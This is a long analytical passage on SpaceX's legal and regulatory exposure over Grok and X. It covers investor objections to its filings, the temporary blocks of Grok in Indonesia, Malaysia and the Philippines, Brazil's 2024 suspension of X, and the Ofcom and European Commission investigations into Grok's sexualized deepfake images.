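SOC Investment Group, which advises pension funds affiliated with trade unions, raised more specific objections. It had already cautioned investors about SpaceX's valuation, transparency and governance, according to Law360's *Activist Warns SpaceX Investors Over Valuation, Governance*. On 16 June, four days after trading began, it wrote to SEC Chair Atkins and the other commissioners that SpaceX had left out important facts about xAI. Most of xAI's co-founders had left between February and late March, and Musk had written in March that the company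 was "being rebuilt from the foundations up." SOC said SpaceX had disclosed neither fact and had not discussed whether to test xAI's assets for impairment, a lasting fall in value that a company must record in its accounts.

Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports that SOC owned no SpaceX shares. SpaceX did not immediately respond to the outlet's request for comment, and the SEC declined to discuss a specific company.

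The argument about impairment is weaker than it first appears because SpaceX had no $250 billion asset to write down. The deal valued xAI at that amount, but Musk controlled both companies, so SpaceX combined their existing accounts and did not record xAI at the purchase price. SpaceX's total assets were only $102 billion at the end of March. An impairment test could still have found that particular xAI assets had lost value.

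The point about staff is stronger, and it bears on Grok's access to markets, though SOC did not make that connection. The co-founders left in the same weeks that xAI was supposed to be bringing Grok's image generator under control, and regulators who want a product changed depend on the people who know how to change it. An investor judging whether xAI could satisfy Ofcom or the European Commission would have wanted to know that most of its founders had gone.

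### Reports since the flotation

As a listed company, SpaceX must report every quarter, so it has had two opportunities since June to revise what it told investors. Its August report described the disputes more concretely than the risk factor had. *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (Swift, 2026) lists legal costs over Grok's sexualized deepfakes, disputes about content moderation in Europe and the United States, a privacy case in a federal court in California, and patent cases in Texas and elsewhere. The $354 million reserve relates to these matters, several of which have nothing to do with Grok's images.

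SpaceX's third-quarter report, *Form 10-Q* (2026), followed in October. Its opening pages refer readers to the risk factors in the August report and the final prospectus. The table of contents suggests that SpaceX added little. Six sections, including those on legal proceedings and risk factors, begin on page 57, and the list of exhibits starts on page 58. The risk factor about AI products and X had taken up more than two pages in June, so SpaceX cannot have restated it in full.

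A quarterly report has to describe any material changes to the risk factors, so that brevity suggests SpaceX saw none that needed a long explanation, even though several investigations had been open since the winter. Being so brief carries some legal risk, because Alphabet was taken to court over two quarterly reports that referred back to older risk factors in much the same way. SpaceX is in a better position than Alphabet was, since its older warning already admits that it has lost access to markets. It would have less protection if a regulator moved from investigating Grok to restricting it and SpaceX kept referring to the June text.

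Going public gave SpaceX one form of legal protection. In its October report, the company invokes the 1995 law that shields forecasts by listed companies but did not cover the flotation itself. The report also says that its discussion of risks is "not an indication that any such risks have occurred." SpaceX had in fact already lost access to markets, but a reader has to go back to the prospectus to learn this. The company must set out its risk factors in full again in its first annual report, due by the end of March 2027.

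## Countries that had already blocked Grok or X

SpaceX wrote that loss of access "has occurred in the past" but did not name the markets. At least four blocks fit that description, all of which began before SpaceX owned Grok or X. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines each blocked Grok in January 2026 because of the sexualized images, and Brazil suspended X for 39 days in 2024 after the company defied the country's Supreme Court.

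China and Iran have blocked X since 2009, when it was called Twitter, and Russia has blocked it since 2022. But SpaceX was warning about the consequences of inquiries into Grok and X, so the three Southeast Asian blocks match its warning most closely.

### Indonesia

Indonesia's Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs acted first. On 7 January Alexander Sabar, who heads its monitoring of digital services, said that Grok had no specific safeguards against turning people's photographs into pornography, according to *Mengapa Pemerintah RI Menilai Grok Elon Musk Bermasalah?* (Mediana, 2026) in the newspaper Kompas. Three days later the ministry blocked Grok and summoned X to explain itself.

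The ministry relied on its own 2020 regulation on private operators of online services. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs issued order suspending Grok* (2026) cites Article 9, which requires operators to ensure that their systems do not contain, facilitate or spread prohibited material. Because the article covers facilitating, the ministry had to show only that Grok helped users make such material, not that xAI had published any. The state news agency ANTARA (2026) describes the regulation as giving the government broad authority to restrict platforms that fail to moderate such content.

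The order covered the Grok application and left X online. It lasted until 1 February, when the ministry announced a "conditional normalization" after X Corp, the American company that runs X, wrote to the minister, Meutya Hafid. According to ANTARA, the company promised stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features, tighter internal policies and a procedure for responding to incidents. Sabar called the letter "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision" and said the ministry would block Grok again if it found violations.

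### Malaysia

Malaysia blocked Grok on 11 January, a day after Indonesia. Malaysia's communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, said the restriction did not cover the rest of X (Bernama, 2026).

The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission had first sent notices to X Corp and xAI on 3 and 8 January, asking for technical measures and effective content controls. According to Bernama, X Corp's replies on 7 and 9 January dealt mainly with how users could report harmful content. The commission concluded that the replies did not address the risks in Grok's design. That objection was reasonable, because reporting only helps after Grok has made an image and someone has seen it.

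The commission cited Section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, which makes it an offense to send obscene or grossly offensive content over a network but does not itself authorize blocking websites. In other cases, it has relied on Section 263, which requires internet providers to help prevent offenses on their networks. The commission called the block of Grok a precautionary measure while the legal and regulatory process continued, and Fahmi said legal action against X was also under consideration.

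Officials met representatives of the company on 21 January and lifted the restriction two days later. ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) reports that the commission did so after confirming that X had put in "additional preventive and safety measures." The commission promised to deal firmly with any further breach of Malaysian law. (ContentAsia also has Indonesia restoring access by 26 January, but the Indonesian ministry's own announcement came on 1 February.)

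### The Philippines

The Philippine block was the shortest, from 16 to 21 January. Henry Aguda, the secretary of information and communications technology, said people were using Grok for child pornography and that the government could not delay. The National Telecommunications Commission then told internet providers to block Grok nationwide, according to FEU Advocate's *PH restores Grok access after ban over AI-generated sexual content*. The government cited laws against child pornography and cybercrime, and the country's cybercrime center called the block a temporary measure during legal and technical reviews.

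The Philippines blocked Grok two days after X announced its worldwide limits on editing pictures of real people, so the announcement alone did not satisfy the government. xAI then contacted the cybercrime center directly. Interaksyon's *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026) quotes the center's statement that xAI had said Grok would "no longer use any content manipulation."

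Taken literally, that would stop Grok from editing any photographs in the Philippines, which goes well beyond X's worldwide rule on revealing clothes. The Sun Daily's *Philippines lifts ban on Musk's Grok AI after content changes* (2026) reports more narrowly that xAI agreed to remove deepfake and pornographic features for the local market. The narrower promise seems more likely, though either would have made Grok different in the Philippines than elsewhere. Agencies led by the cybercrime center and the telecommunications commission carried out a technical assessment before access returned. "We checked the safeguards that xAI has put in place, and we are satisfied," said Renato Paraiso, the center's deputy executive director.

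### What the three blocks could reach

An internet provider can stop its customers from connecting to Grok's website or app. Blocking Grok's replies inside X is much harder, because they arrive over the same encrypted connection as the rest of X. Unless X cooperated, providers would have had to block all of X. The three blocks therefore probably worked better against standalone Grok than against the Grok account on X, which had posted millions of images in public. Malaysia's commission, however, described its restriction as covering the Grok application "on the X platform," which suggests it wanted to block both.

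Even on the standalone service, users could get around a block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country. Trajano (2026) warned in *Grok*, a commentary from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, that bans by single countries could encourage such evasion or push the material onto less regulated services.

The blocks were more useful as leverage. By the end of January, xAI or X had negotiated with three governments and made promises to each. How much those promises changed is less clear. Reuters reporters could still get sexualized images from Grok after Malaysia and the Philippines had restored access. Their tests showed that a government would have been unwise to rely on the company's general assurances, but not that xAI had broken its word in Southeast Asia, because the reporters were testing from the United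 States and Britain.

### Other countries, and the months since

Few other governments went as far. In July 2025, a Turkish court had blocked some of Grok's posts, though not the whole service, after the chatbot generated insults about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. In January 2026, British ministers publicly discussed banning X, but Canada's minister for AI, Evan Solomon, said his government was not considering a ban. Japan's Cabinet Office summoned X's local subsidiary and raised the possibility of "administrative guidance," which is non-binding advice under a law without penalties.

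Trajano doubts that religious conservatism explains why the three Southeast Asian states moved first, since other conservative societies faced similar harms and acted less aggressively. Trajano thinks experience with blocking is a better explanation. All three governments had already blocked sites over pornography, gambling or illegal sales, so they had the laws and technical routine ready. If that is right, the countries most likely to block Grok again are those that regularly block other sites, which excludes Britain and most of the EU.

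None of the three countries appears to have renewed its block by December 2026, although Indonesia had threatened to do so and journalists were still finding sexualized images of real women on Grok in April and June.

Minnesota banned apps that let users "nudify" images, a newer kind of restriction that targets a function rather than a whole product. xAI called the law the first of its kind in the United States and sued on 29 July, arguing that the ban was too broad and that less restrictive alternatives existed. US District Judge Donovan Frank refused to halt the law before it took effect on 1 August, but the lawsuit continued. According to *Суддя відхиляє прохання xAI заблокувати заборону Міннесоти на додатки для «оголення»* (Сизов, 2026), an article on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, Frank noted that xAI had waited almost three months after the law was signed, which suggested that the harm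 was not immediate. Such a law leaves Grok available as long as xAI disables one feature, so it threatens a much smaller loss than the January blocks did.

### Brazil's suspension of X in 2024

Brazil's dispute with X was over orders to block accounts, not over Grok. Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court judge, was overseeing inquiries into online disinformation and attacks on the country's democratic institutions. He ordered X to block accounts linked to the inquiries, including some that belonged to supporters of former president Jair Bolsonaro. Musk called the orders censorship. X refused to comply with some of them, and the court began to fine the company.

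On 17 August 2024 X closed its Brazilian office, saying that Moraes had threatened to arrest its legal representative. The service stayed online and kept earning money in Brazil, but Brazilian law requires foreign companies operating there to have a local representative who can receive court orders and answer for the company. On 28 August Moraes gave X 24 hours to appoint one.

X let the deadline pass, and on 30 August Moraes ordered the suspension of the whole network. The suspension would last until X obeyed the earlier orders, paid its fines and named a representative. The telecommunications regulator passed the order on to internet providers. Moraes also threatened fines of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day for people who used a VPN to reach X. The original order also required Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores, but he withdrew that instruction within hours. A panel of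 five judges, including Moraes, unanimously upheld the suspension on 2 September.

In mid-September, X changed how it routed its traffic and became available again to many Brazilians, which the company said was inadvertent. Moraes imposed a new fine of 5 million reais a day, and access soon stopped. X then met all three demands by blocking the accounts, appointing a representative and paying fines totaling about 28.6 million reais, or roughly $5 million. Moraes lifted the suspension on 8 October.

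Reuters chose this case to illustrate SpaceX's warning, and it is the largest loss of access on the list because it blocked all of X in one of the network's biggest markets. It is less useful as a guide to the investigations of Grok. X lost access because it openly defied a court and left the court without a representative to deal with, not because of an adverse finding about its product. A company that responds to regulators and pays its fines, even while appealing them, is in a different position.

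### Starlink's frozen accounts

To collect the fines from X, which was leaving the country, Moraes froze Starlink's Brazilian accounts in late August, reasoning that Musk's businesses formed a single economic group in practice. Starlink objected that it had no part in the dispute. Many of SpaceX's shareholders owned nothing in X, so the order in effect made them help pay for another company's conduct. Another judge on the court rejected Starlink's challenge on procedural grounds.

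For a few days Starlink refused to block X for its customers unless the court unfroze its money. The telecommunications regulator warned that Starlink could lose its license, and on 3 September the company agreed to block X. In mid-September the court took about 18 million reais from X and Starlink to cover fines, about 11 million from Starlink, and then lifted the freeze.

SpaceX's *S-1/A* discusses the "Brazil Asset Seizure" separately from Grok, under a heading about "unstable, malicious or arbitrary legal regimes and authorities." SpaceX wrote that similar seizures could happen in Brazil or elsewhere, and that it might never recover the assets. It also said that providing free service to customers, as Starlink did during the freeze, could have a material effect on its finances. The passage had already appeared in SpaceX's *DRS*, the confidential draft from March. It mentions X's alleged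 violations of Brazilian law but not the suspension of X, so it does not show which markets SpaceX had in mind in its warning about Grok.

Washington Technology's *SpaceX's biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026) presents the Brazilian case as an example of how Musk's outside entanglements could hurt SpaceX. That was a fair description in 2024, when SpaceX could say, as it still does in the prospectus, that X was "only affiliated with Mr. Musk." Now that SpaceX owns X, the objection about innocent shareholders is much weaker.

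Brazil made Starlink pay X's fines, but it never barred Starlink from the country over X's conduct. Starlink's license came under threat because Starlink itself refused to carry out an order. The case suggests that a determined court may reach SpaceX's other assets to collect fines over Grok, but it gives much less reason to expect that a country would shut out Starlink because of Grok.

### How fast the blocks came, and what they cost

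Indonesia blocked Grok three days after its first public finding, and Malaysia did so eight days after its first notice. The Philippines blocked it within a day of announcing its decision. Brazil suspended X two days after issuing an ultimatum, following a dispute that had lasted months. In each case the authority that made the decision could put it into effect immediately, and the company's chance to argue its case came mostly afterwards.

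None of the governments that blocked Grok or X sought a permanent ban. The blocks of Grok lasted 22, 12 and 5 days and ended when the company offered changes that officials accepted. Trajano notes that the governments had presented these blocks from the start as conditional and corrective. X was blocked for longer in Brazil, but it could have shortened that block by appointing a representative in August.

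Nobody seems to have published a measurement of what the blocks of Grok cost, but the sums were almost certainly small. Grok's subscriptions bring in about $625,000 a day worldwide, based on the rough estimate of $228 million a year. Even if a tenth of the subscribers had lived in Indonesia, which is unlikely, 22 days without access would have put only about $1.4 million at risk, and many of them would have kept paying.

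X lost more in Brazil. Besides the fines, it lost some of its audience and more than five weeks of advertising revenue, an amount it has not disclosed. The rival network Bluesky gained more than 2 million users in about a week, most of them Brazilian. Some presumably returned to X in October, but people who try a competitor during a block may stay there after it ends.

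## The British investigation under the Online Safety Act

Under the Online Safety Act, only a court can order an online service blocked in Britain, and only if Ofcom, the communications regulator, applies for the order. A British minister therefore cannot block a service within days, as Indonesia's did. Ofcom opened its investigation of X on 12 January 2026, two days after Indonesia blocked Grok. Almost eleven months later, it was still gathering evidence and had not formally accused the company of breaking the law.

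### What Ofcom has to decide

The Act requires a social network to assess the risk that people in Britain will come across illegal content on its service, take proportionate measures to prevent this, and remove such content swiftly once it knows about it. It doesn't make the network liable for every illegal picture that someone posts. The duties have applied since March 2025, according to *The Online Safety Act*, a briefing for members of Parliament (Woodhouse, 2026). The preventive measures target "priority" illegal content, which includes intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material.

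When users share AI-generated content, including pictures, on a social network, the Act treats it like content made by a person, according to *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*, a guide by the law firm Katten.

XIUC, the Irish company that provides X in Britain, also had to update its risk assessment before making any significant change to the service. This may be the easiest breach for Ofcom to prove, because it depends on whether XIUC assessed the risks of the image-editing feature before X introduced it in December. Whether its safeguards were proportionate is a matter of judgment, which the company can dispute for much longer.

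Ofcom has written only that the images "may amount to" intimate image abuse or child sexual abuse material. A picture of an adult in swimwear or underwear does not necessarily meet the legal definition of an intimate image. At the height of the episode, sharing an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent was already an offense, but making one was not. Parliament had approved an offense of making them in 2025, but ministers brought it into force only in February 2026, prompted by the controversy over Grok, according to Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026).

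### From January to October

Ofcom contacted X on Monday 5 January and gave it until Friday to explain how it was protecting British users. X replied on time. Ofcom then carried out what it called an expedited assessment (Ofcom, 2026) and opened the formal case the following Monday. When X announced restrictions on editing pictures of real people, Ofcom welcomed them but continued investigating because it also wanted to know what had gone wrong.

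In the week after opening the case, Ofcom sent X the first of several legally binding requests for information. A company that answers such a request late, inaccurately or incompletely can expect a fine for that alone.

Ofcom also collected its own evidence in February and March. Its researchers used X, and Grok inside X, from accounts and devices that Ofcom managed, and recorded what they observed. Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2023), a page it updates when it plans new research, describes the work as part of the investigation. Digital Policy Alert calls it a behavioral audit. Ofcom has not published the results. They could matter a great deal because the researchers tested X after the January restrictions. Evidence from December and early January can show that XIUC broke the law then, but not that a breach continued.

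In May X made separate commitments to Ofcom on illegal hate and terrorist content. It promised to review suspected posts within 24 hours on average and to send Ofcom performance data every quarter for a year, according to The Next Web's *Musk's X commits to UK regulator on hate speech*. By October X had met its speed targets, though Ofcom was still concerned about how it handled such content. This does not settle the Grok case, but it shows X negotiating with its British regulator, whereas in Brazil in 2024 it had defied a court.

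On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the investigation and stopped examining whether XIUC had met its duties to assess risks to children, protect them from harmful content, and handle complaints about such content. Ofcom had found that accounts without a verified adult age could, in certain circumstances, still open pornography that X was supposed to keep behind an age check. XIUC had changed its systems immediately after Ofcom raised the problem. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) describes the problem as "not directly related" to the reports about Grok that had led to the case.

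Ofcom made no findings on those duties and may return to them, so it has not cleared XIUC. It is still investigating XIUC's compliance with the duties on illegal content, including those on intimate images of adults and on sexual abuse material showing children.

Ofcom wrote that it was still gathering evidence and examining whether it had reasonable grounds to believe that XIUC had broken the law. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) made a decision sound closer than it was by reporting that the investigation had entered a new phase in which Ofcom would decide whether X had met its legal duties. Ofcom aimed to publish another update before the end of the year, but on 2 December its case page still showed 14 October as the date of the latest update.

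If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds, it must send XIUC a provisional notice of contravention setting out its views and evidence. XIUC can then respond in full before Ofcom makes a final decision. Ofcom warned in February that such cases typically take months. With the notice and XIUC's response still to come, a final decision before 2027 is very unlikely.

### Fines, and whose revenue counts

Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its "qualifying worldwide revenue," whichever is greater. It can also order the company to take specific steps to comply or to repair the harm.

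The limit normally depends on the revenue that the provider, here XIUC, earns from services the Act regulates. Revenue from Starlink subscriptions and data center leases would not count. But the Act also allows Ofcom to hold a parent company jointly liable for a subsidiary's failure, and the limit then depends on the whole group's revenue. Ofcom has named only XIUC so far. It would have to notify SpaceX and hear its objections before holding the company liable, so a provisional notice should give investors the first clear sign of which limit applies.

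Ten percent of the AI segment's 2025 revenue is $320 million, and ten percent of the whole SpaceX group's is almost $1.9 billion. A decision in 2027 would probably use the figures for 2026, which are much higher. Ten percent is the maximum, though. The actual fine must be proportionate, and Ofcom has published guidelines for setting it. A fine would go to the Treasury rather than to the people in the pictures, who have to sue for compensation, as the MP Jess Asato has done.

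Ofcom's record so far gives little idea of what a fine for X would be. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter of 6 October to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, Oliver Griffiths (2026) reported 31 fines against 11 providers, totaling just over £7 million. Only two providers had paid, for a combined £135,000, or less than 2% of the total.

Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety work, said that most of the early cases involved small services based abroad, some of them organized to avoid enforcement. Larger companies usually own assets in Britain that bailiffs can seize. XIUC is Irish, so Ofcom's leverage would depend on what XIUC, or a parent held liable with it, owns in Britain. SpaceX could hardly ignore a large fine anyway, because it has to report to shareholders every quarter.

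### What it would take to block X

The Act calls its strongest remedies business disruption measures. A court can order payment firms to stop processing a service's subscriptions, or advertisers to withdraw from it. That alone would be serious for a network that depends largely on advertising. If such an order would not be enough to prevent significant harm, the court can order internet providers to block the service or app stores to remove it.

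Ofcom can apply for either kind of order only while the provider is still breaking its duties. Griffiths complained to the Lords committee about this condition because a service can avoid an order by blocking British users or taking its site down, then return later. A large company can take the less drastic step of fixing the problem, as XIUC did with its age checks in October, and Ofcom set that part of the case aside.

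X's January restrictions make a continuing breach harder to prove over Grok, too. They left the problem largely in private exchanges with the chatbot rather than in public posts, where the duties on illegal content clearly apply. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that an image a chatbot makes for one person, without searching the internet, generally falls outside those duties unless it can be shared with other users. Ofcom would have a stronger case if it relied on what stayed public, such as the images NBC News found in April, or on a risk assessment that XIUC never corrected.

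In urgent cases, a court can make an interim order before Ofcom has finished investigating. To get one, Ofcom must show that the provider is *likely* to be failing in its duties, and that the risk and severity of the harm make it inappropriate to wait. Griffiths wrote that in practice this takes a similar level of evidence to a full order, though it sounds easier. In the second week of January, when the case for urgency was strongest, Ofcom had only X's first reply and its own quick assessment, and X changed the product before Ofcom had gathered much more.

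The court must also find the order appropriate and proportionate to preventing significant harm to people in Britain. A block would cut off millions of people who use X for purposes unrelated to Grok. A judge would surely ask whether Ofcom could protect people equally well by ordering XIUC to disable image editing for British users. Ofcom has called a block a "significant regulatory intervention" that it was unlikely to seek routinely because of the effect on freedom of expression.

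When Ofcom opened its case against X, it gave an example of where it might use these powers. It had warned the provider of a suicide forum that, if any breach continued, it was prepared to go to court soon after the deadline for replying to its provisional decision. Ofcom intended to complete the provisional stage first even in that case, where lives were at stake and the site was much smaller, and it has not yet reached that stage with X.

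Griffiths suggested several changes to the law. Ofcom would like to be able to obtain orders before a breach recurs, or because a company has not paid its fine, and to need only grounds for suspicion when it asks for an interim order. It would also like clearer authority to extend an order to copies of a blocked site. Most of these changes are aimed at small, evasive operators. The most important suggestion for X would let Ofcom require urgent interim action from a provider without going to court. If Ofcom had had that power in January, it might have been able to make X switch off image editing in Britain within days. Griffiths was only offering ideas for the committee's inquiry, and Parliament would have to legislate first.

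A full block of X in Britain looks unlikely on the present evidence. A fine or an order to change how Grok works on X seems more likely. Ofcom can impose a fine even for a breach that has ended. XIUC could comply with an order by turning off a feature in Britain alone, because the Act doesn't require a platform to restrict what people see in other countries.

### "All options" and the charge of censorship

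British politicians spoke as if a ban were much closer. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, said in early January that he had asked for "all options" to be on the table. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said Ofcom would have the government's full support if it decided to block X. But Ofcom is independent, and the Act gives ministers no power to block a service themselves. The government could encourage Ofcom, change the law or stop using X, but only changing the law would alter X's legal position.

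In November 2025, before the images appeared, more than 30 MPs and peers from several parties asked Ofcom to investigate whether X was complying with the Act, according to Crowther's *Ofcom launches formal investigation X Grok sexualised imagery*.

Musk accused the British government of wanting to suppress free speech. Ars Technica's *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship* reports that he described Grok's critics as looking for an "excuse for censorship." Sky News' *Ofcom investigating X* (2026) quotes a British politician who did not welcome the Grok feature but feared that "we will end up suppressing Grok and further suppressing free speech."

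This is a strong objection to blocking the whole of X, and Ofcom had raised the same concern. It is a much weaker objection to the investigation. Ofcom does not tell platforms which posts or accounts to remove. It is examining whether XIUC assessed and reduced the risk of content that is already a crime to share, and it would be hard to defend publicly posting an image that digitally undresses a stranger as political speech. Rival chatbots also refused requests for such images, apparently without any British regulator requiring it.

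Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican member of Congress, soon threatened to introduce legislation sanctioning Starmer and Britain if the government banned X. A single member cannot impose sanctions, but the threat was somewhat credible because the US State Department had announced visa bans in December 2025 on five Europeans whom it accused of pressing American platforms to censor speech. One of them was Imran Ahmed, the head of CCDH, which later counted Grok's images.

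Britain never banned X, so the threat of action by Congress was never tested. There is no public evidence that the threat changed Ofcom's decisions, and the Act's conditions are enough to explain why Ofcom did not seek a block. The threat would matter more if Ofcom applied for a block, or if ministers had to decide whether to give it stronger powers.

### Why Ofcom could not pursue standalone Grok

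In January Ofcom also questioned xAI, which replied on the same day as X. On 3 February Ofcom said it was not investigating xAI, because the Act did not let it investigate the creation of illegal images by standalone Grok.

The difficulty lies in how the Act defines the services it covers. Broadly, it applies to services where users encounter one another's content, search services, and services that publish pornography. It does not cover a chatbot that talks to one person at a time, does not search several websites or databases, and cannot produce pornography. It covers Grok in part. Grok can search the internet, for example, but a picture it creates without searching is not search content, and a picture that only the user who made it can see is not shared with other users.

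Whether the duties on illegal content cover a picture can therefore depend on where Grok delivers it. XIUC has duties about a picture that Grok posts under a stranger's photograph on X, but xAI has none of those duties when the standalone app gives the same picture to one user, even if possessing it is a crime. Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026) also notes that standalone chatbots do not fit neatly into the Act's definition of a user-to-user service.

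Ofcom was still considering a case against xAI over a separate duty, which requires services that publish pornography to keep children out with highly effective age checks. Digital Policy Alert therefore goes slightly too far in summarizing the decision as placing xAI outside Ofcom's jurisdiction. AI Forensics had found that standalone Grok could produce pornography, so a case was a real possibility, but none appears to have followed. Even if one did, this law would only allow a penalty for failing to keep children from seeing pornography, and would not cover an adult using Grok to make pornography from a colleague's photograph.

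On the same day, the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, opened its own investigation of both X and xAI under a law that does not depend on these categories.

### New laws on chatbots and nudification tools

On 16 February, the government promised to close the gap. Starmer warned technology companies that "no platform gets a free pass," according to City AM. Parliament's response, the Crime and Policing Act, became law on 29 April but did not by itself bring standalone chatbots under Ofcom's supervision.

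Section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the technology secretary amend the Online Safety Act by regulation to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content or from the use of AI services to commit priority offenses. The regulations could require xAI to assess the risks of standalone Grok and prevent it from generating illegal images, and could extend Ofcom's enforcement powers to cover those duties. Those powers include fines and applications for business disruption measures, so standalone Grok could for the first time be blocked in Britain over illegal images. The regulations can cover companies abroad whose services have sufficient links with Britain.

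Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* pointed out that this power is broad, since ministers can change any provision of the Online Safety Act in relation to such content. The new law does protect the definition of "harm." Parliament must approve the regulations but cannot rewrite them. The arrangement suits a technology that changes quickly, but it leaves companies unsure of their duties until ministers publish a draft. The technology secretary must either lay draft regulations before Parliament or report on progress toward them by 31 December 2026.

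Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* bans nudification tools. Since 29 June it has been an offense in England and Wales to make or supply something, including an online service, for use as a generator of intimate images. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. Directors and managers who consented to the offense or connived at it are also liable.

When Kendall announced the plan in January, it was unclear whether a ban would cover tools with many purposes, as Burton noted in *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes*. The final text leaves room to argue about whether it covers Grok. Prosecutors must show that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the company supplied the tool *for use* in generating intimate images. An app that only undresses people plainly meets this test. Most people use Grok for other things, which helps xAI, but Grok's Spicy mode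 and SpaceX's warning about that mode would help the prosecution.

Even if Grok met that test, xAI could defend itself by proving that it took all reasonable steps to prevent people from making such images without consent. A filter that blocks most attempts might not be enough if competitors' filters block more, and a court would probably consider how quickly xAI responded when it learned of failures. The offense cannot apply to what Grok did in January, before the law took effect, but it can apply to any image tool that xAI has supplied in England and Wales since June, whether inside X or separately. It therefore covers standalone Grok where the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content do not.

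The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes a separate offense covering AI models optimized to create child sexual abuse material. The offense fits specialized models better than a general one like Grok, and it had not come into force as of August.

Under a stricter rule, platforms must also take down nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a report and stop people from uploading them again, according to MLex's summary of the Act in *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). Executives can be personally liable for failures, according to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* (2026). In September Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of intimate images and deepfakes. These rules mainly affect X, where the pictures circulate, rather than the app that makes them.

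Ministers can also restrict children's access to particular online services or features under a second law passed in April, the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act. Stephenson Harwood expects chatbots to be among the services affected (*AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*, 2026). If ministers applied an age limit to Grok, xAI would lose its younger British users without anyone having to prove it had broken the law.

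## The European Commission's case under the Digital Services Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, opened its investigation of Grok on 26 January 2026, two weeks after Ofcom opened the British one. The Commission can fine X without going to court, but it cannot itself block the network, and the process for getting a block is even longer than in Britain. By early December, the Commission had not announced any findings about Grok.

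### What the Commission is investigating

The Digital Services Act (DSA) imposes its heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The Commission itself enforces these duties, which apply to X. Article 34 requires X to assess the "systemic risks" that arise from the design or use of its service, including the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to fundamental rights such as privacy and dignity. X must repeat the assessment every year and before introducing any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 35 requires it to reduce the risks with "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures.

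The Commission is examining whether X did this when it built Grok into the network. In *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission wrote that the risks "seem to have materialised, exposing citizens in the EU to serious harm." It added that opening the investigation did not prejudge the outcome.

The Commission also wants to know whether X wrote a separate report on the risks of Grok's features before deploying them, and sent it to the Commission. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) describes this as a report that X will have to produce, but X was required to produce it before deployment. As in Britain, a missing risk assessment may be the easiest breach to prove. Suzanne Vergnolle, a French legal scholar, reviewed the three annual risk reports that X has published and found that none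 of them mentioned Grok as a potential risk (*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026). X could have sent the Commission an unpublished assessment, but there is no public sign that it did.

The DSA suits the Grok case better in one respect than the British law does, because it also lets the Commission consider what Grok does in private chats on X, where much of the problem remained after January. Article 34 covers risks from the design of the whole service, whereas Ofcom's powers largely depend on whether other users could see a picture.

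The Commission can apply the Act's heaviest duties to a chatbot, as it did to ChatGPT in August, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*. For those duties to apply to Grok's standalone app and website, they would need 45 million monthly users in the EU. SpaceX counted only 117 million users of Grok's AI features worldwide in March, including those on X, so the app and website almost certainly fall short.

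Article 34 covers a platform's "related systems" as well as the platform, and Vergnolle argues that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X or a related system. If the Commission agreed, X might have to assess the risks of the separate Grok app too. The Commission has not announced that it reads Article 34 this way, and its January statement concerned only Grok's deployment in X.

On the same day, the Commission extended an older case against X, opened in December 2023, to cover all the risks of X's recommender system, the software that chooses which posts people see. X had recently said it would switch to a recommender based on Grok. This part of the case has little to do with sexualized images, but it means the Commission could object to how Grok ranks posts as well as to the images it generates.

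National regulators lost their DSA powers over the suspected breaches when the Commission took the case. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, is assisting because XIUC, the company that provides X in the EU, is Irish. Other authorities can still act under other laws, as the Irish Data Protection Commission has done.

### No announced findings after ten months

In September 2025, before the image episode, the Commission sent X questions about Grok, including about antisemitic posts that Grok's account had published that summer. In early January 2026 it ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year. The order only preserved evidence and did not require X to change Grok, although at least one French-language headline called it a *mesure conservatoire*, a term that can also mean an interim measure.

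The Commission has not announced any interim measures or binding commitments over Grok since then. It must publish both kinds of decision, so it is unlikely that either exists, although publication can lag. It does not have to publish preliminary findings, the formal statement of its objections. But it announced its preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok this autumn, and would very likely announce any in the more prominent Grok case.

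In January the Commission warned that it might impose interim measures "in the absence of meaningful adjustments to the X service." X had announced its restrictions on edits of real people twelve days earlier, which made an urgent order harder to justify. But an official said the changes did not remove the Commission's broader concerns and that X lacked "effective mitigating measures," according to a Guardian report excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images*.

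### From questions to daily penalties

The Commission can demand information from X, interview people who agree to talk, and inspect the company's premises. It can fine a company up to 1% of annual turnover for giving false or incomplete answers.

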